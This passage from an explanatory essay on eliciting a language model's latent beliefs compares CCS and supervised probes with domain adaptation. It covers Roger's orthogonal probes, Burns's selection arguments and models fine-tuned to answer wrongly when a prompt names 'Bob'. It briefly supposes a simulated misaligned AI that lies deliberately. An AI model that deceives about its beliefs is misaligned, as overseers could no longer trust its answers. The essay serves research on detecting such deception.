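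Farquhar and colleagues also reject the idea of listing the few truth-like features and picking one. They argue that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe is useful for predicting internet text. This argument doesn't establish how many such features a model has. Going by the label count above, a list of thousands would not in itself rule out the approach. The harder problems would be knowing that the list was complete and separating features that nearly always agree.

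In the main experiment, Roger enumerated CCS probes, finding one, then another at right angles to it, then a third at right angles to both, and so on up to 20. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 rounds. With UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, it went from 92 per cent in the first round to 91 in the second. Roger concluded that identifying the model's beliefs takes more than a few bits. Naming one of 20 probes takes 4.3 bits, but combinations of good probes are often good too. If each of the 20 can be in or out of the combination, choosing among the $2^{20}$ combinations takes 20 bits.

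In a comment below Roger's post, Burns agreed that CCS does not find a unique direction but doubted that the 20 probes represented different features. An artificial example shows how different directions can represent the same feature. Suppose a model's activations are 20 numbers, all equal to 1 for true statements and to −1 for false ones. Each number by itself classifies every statement correctly, so the 20 directions always give the same answer even though they are at right angles to each other. Choosing one of them takes 4.3 bits but does not improve accuracy.

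Another of Roger's results supports this reading. After Roger removed the direction joining the average activations for true and for false statements, neither CCS nor a supervised probe could do better than chance. Burns saw this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. Other commenters pointed out that simple artificial data behave the same way, so the result may be weak evidence about language models.

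Accuracy alone cannot settle whether a few bits would identify what a model believes, because two probes that are right 92 and 91 per cent of the time could disagree on anything from 1 to 17 per cent of questions. A user could measure this disagreement without labels, including on the hard questions that matter. Choosing between near-duplicate probes, however, can take thousands of labels on randomly chosen questions. The choice makes little difference on the labelled questions, but two such probes could disagree more on harder ones.

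### Is the belief on the list?

Labels cannot pick out the right candidate if it is missing from the list, as with the DivDis heads that had never learned the hardest picture. Burns expects the model's belief to be among the candidates because of how a model should respond to a prompt containing very hard questions with correct answers. A model that predicts text well enough should continue with more correct answers if it knows them, so it would be useful for the model to represent whether a statement is true, much as current models represent whether a review is favourable.

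Burns also sees a reason for doubt in MuZero, a program that plays board games better than people but does not connect what it has learned to language. A language model might likewise know things without computing whether a given sentence about them is true. Burns thinks suitable prompts or changes to training could probably fix this.

The prompt matters in current models too. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that told Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. The unsupervised methods were more accurate with the second prompt. A search with one prompt may therefore miss a feature that a search with another would find.

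It could also be hard to notice that the model's belief is missing from the list of candidates. In most selection problems, a low score for the best candidate is a sign that the pool is poor. Here, the feature for what people would say should score well on any question people can check, so the best score could be high even if the model's belief is missing.

### Checkable questions as a source domain

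Where selection with a few labels succeeded, the labels came from the data on which the choice mattered. For GPT-n, the labels would come from questions that people can check, but the choice matters on questions that they can't. This is like using labelled photographs to choose a model for drawings in domain adaptation.

One experiment with Alice shows the difficulty on a small scale. The task was to name the topic of a short text. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice answered correctly except when the text was about a company, because Alice disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues oriented the probes using only texts on other topics, on which CCS did well. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answers, although the runs differed only in their random starting points.

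A user choosing among these runs would gain little from labels for texts about animals or films, since both kinds of probe are accurate on them. A few labels for texts about companies would be enough to choose between the two kinds, because they give opposite answers there. The choice takes one bit in either case, but how hard that bit is to get depends on which questions the user can label.

Labels from people can also favor the wrong feature. Suppose people are wrong about 2 per cent of the questions they think they have checked, and the model's beliefs about those questions are correct. The feature for what people would say then agrees with every label, while the model's belief agrees with 98 per cent of them. Random mistakes in labels tend to cancel out as the number of labels grows, but these do not, so more labels make the wrong choice more certain. To avoid this, labels would have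 to come from questions settled by something other than opinion, such as a measurement or a proof.

Some experiments are more encouraging. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In one dataset, the model learned to place a city in the Northern Hemisphere for Bob whenever the city lay east of Greenwich. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They used labels for only the easy questions to choose which layer to probe.

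The table shows the percentage of the AUROC gap that the probes recovered. A score of 0 matches a probe that learned Bob's answers (AUROC 0.53), and 100 matches a probe trained on true answers in Alice's contexts (0.87). CRC is a simpler method related to CCS that uses the main direction in which contrast pairs vary.

| Method | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions, without labels |
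|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | 75 | – |
| CCS | 54 | 15 |
| CRC | 54 | 36 |

Labels on easy questions therefore helped a lot on harder ones, even where the model's own answers were wrong. Adding the unlabelled hard questions to the training data made CCS and CRC worse, although Mallen and colleagues used true answers to orient those probes. This drop depended on the prompt. With more varied questions in a standard frame, CRC on one model did about as well with all the data (67 per cent) as with the easy questions alone (64 per cent).

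For CCS and CRC, a probe's AUROC on the easy questions also predicted its AUROC on Bob's hard ones. A user could therefore have ranked these probes using labels for easy questions, as Burns's argument requires. The ranking was much less reliable for supervised probes, some of which followed Bob's answers in the later layers. The team chose the earliest layer whose result on the easy questions was close to the best. They based this rule partly on how different layers did on Bob's questions, so target labels influenced it.

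Transfer can also work between tasks that have little in common. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to detect malicious sequences of computer commands. The probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but 0.67 on the 8-billion version. A user without labelled malicious commands could not have known which result to expect.

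### Choosing without labels

Burns hoped to avoid labels at this stage. If the only two candidate features left are what people would say and what GPT-n believes, a user could try to tell them apart by asking questions that no person can answer. The feature for what people would say should then give a probability near 0.5, while the feature for what GPT-n believes should give one near 0 or 1. Burns credits the idea to Beth Barnes.

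This is a label-free score much like entropy, which failed in domain adaptation because a model can be confident and wrong. Burns's version has the advantage that a user can pick questions on which people clearly have no opinion. But it works only if the model knows the answers and no third candidate is also confident. For example, a feature representing what a fictional genius would say might pass the test as easily as the model's belief.

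Confidence seems to be a poor guide to what current models believe. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with political opinions, some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But for every method without labels from the task itself, the mathematics accounted for less than 60 per cent of the variation in scores, where 50 would mean equal confidence on both. Some methods gave more confident scores on the politics. However, the mixture was artificial, and some probes had simply learned to tell mathematics from politics.

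The other result is Roger's finding that, on new questions, CCS probes often gave both "Yes" and "No" a very high probability of being true, or gave both a very low one. Their loss on test data was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 every time. When CCS combines the two probabilities, a probe that gives both answers a probability of 1 gets $(1 + 0)/2 = 0.5$. This is also the score for "I don't know", so a user applying Burns's test would have to examine the two probabilities separately.

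Training on the unanswerable questions would not solve this. The CCS loss rewards confidence, so training would make every candidate more confident on those questions, including the candidate that tracks what people would say. The score would then measure the same thing as the training loss, which is a known cause of failure in domain adaptation.

Burns suggests a separate test for a model that also represents what a misaligned AI system, one with harmful aims, would say. The two candidates disagree on exactly the questions the misaligned system lies about. If lying has to be deliberate, the misaligned system's own representations should predict those disagreements better than the other candidate's do. A user could check this without knowing any true answers, but it would require separate representations for the two simulated systems, which two directions in the same activations do not provide.

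### Where the analogy is weak

In domain adaptation, the candidates are separately trained models, while Burns's are features of one model. Running that model once on a question gives every candidate's answer, so disagreements are easy to find. But the number of candidates is unlimited, because any two feature directions can be combined into a third. Features of the same activations may also share more mistakes than separate models do, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

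Truth also has a logical structure, unlike the species in a drawing. Burns expects that further constraints based on this structure could push the search towards the model's belief. Farquhar and colleagues doubt it, because the beliefs of any coherent person or character that a model simulates would satisfy the same constraints. They tested only existing methods, so their claim about further constraints remains a prediction.

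The largest difference is in what counts as the right choice. Someone adapting a model to drawings wants accuracy on drawings, whereas someone looking for a model's beliefs wants to know what the model takes to be true, including where it is mistaken. Suppose a model's beliefs about medieval history are wrong on 10 per cent of questions, and the model also represents what specialists would say, which is wrong on 5 per cent. Choosing by accuracy would select the specialists' view. Farquhar and colleagues point out that no well-defined procedure exists for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or what they think the model knows.

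Burns asks the practical question of whether it would be fine to act as though the answers were true. The aim is then accuracy on hard questions, which makes the comparison with domain adaptation closer. Selection may not need to be perfect either. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe no more accurate than people can still be useful if it makes different mistakes, since people could look more carefully where they and the probe disagree.

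Researchers in domain adaptation compared label-free scores with target labels and discovered that some of the scores fail. No such labels exist for questions beyond human ability. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method could then fail without anyone noticing until it did serious damage.
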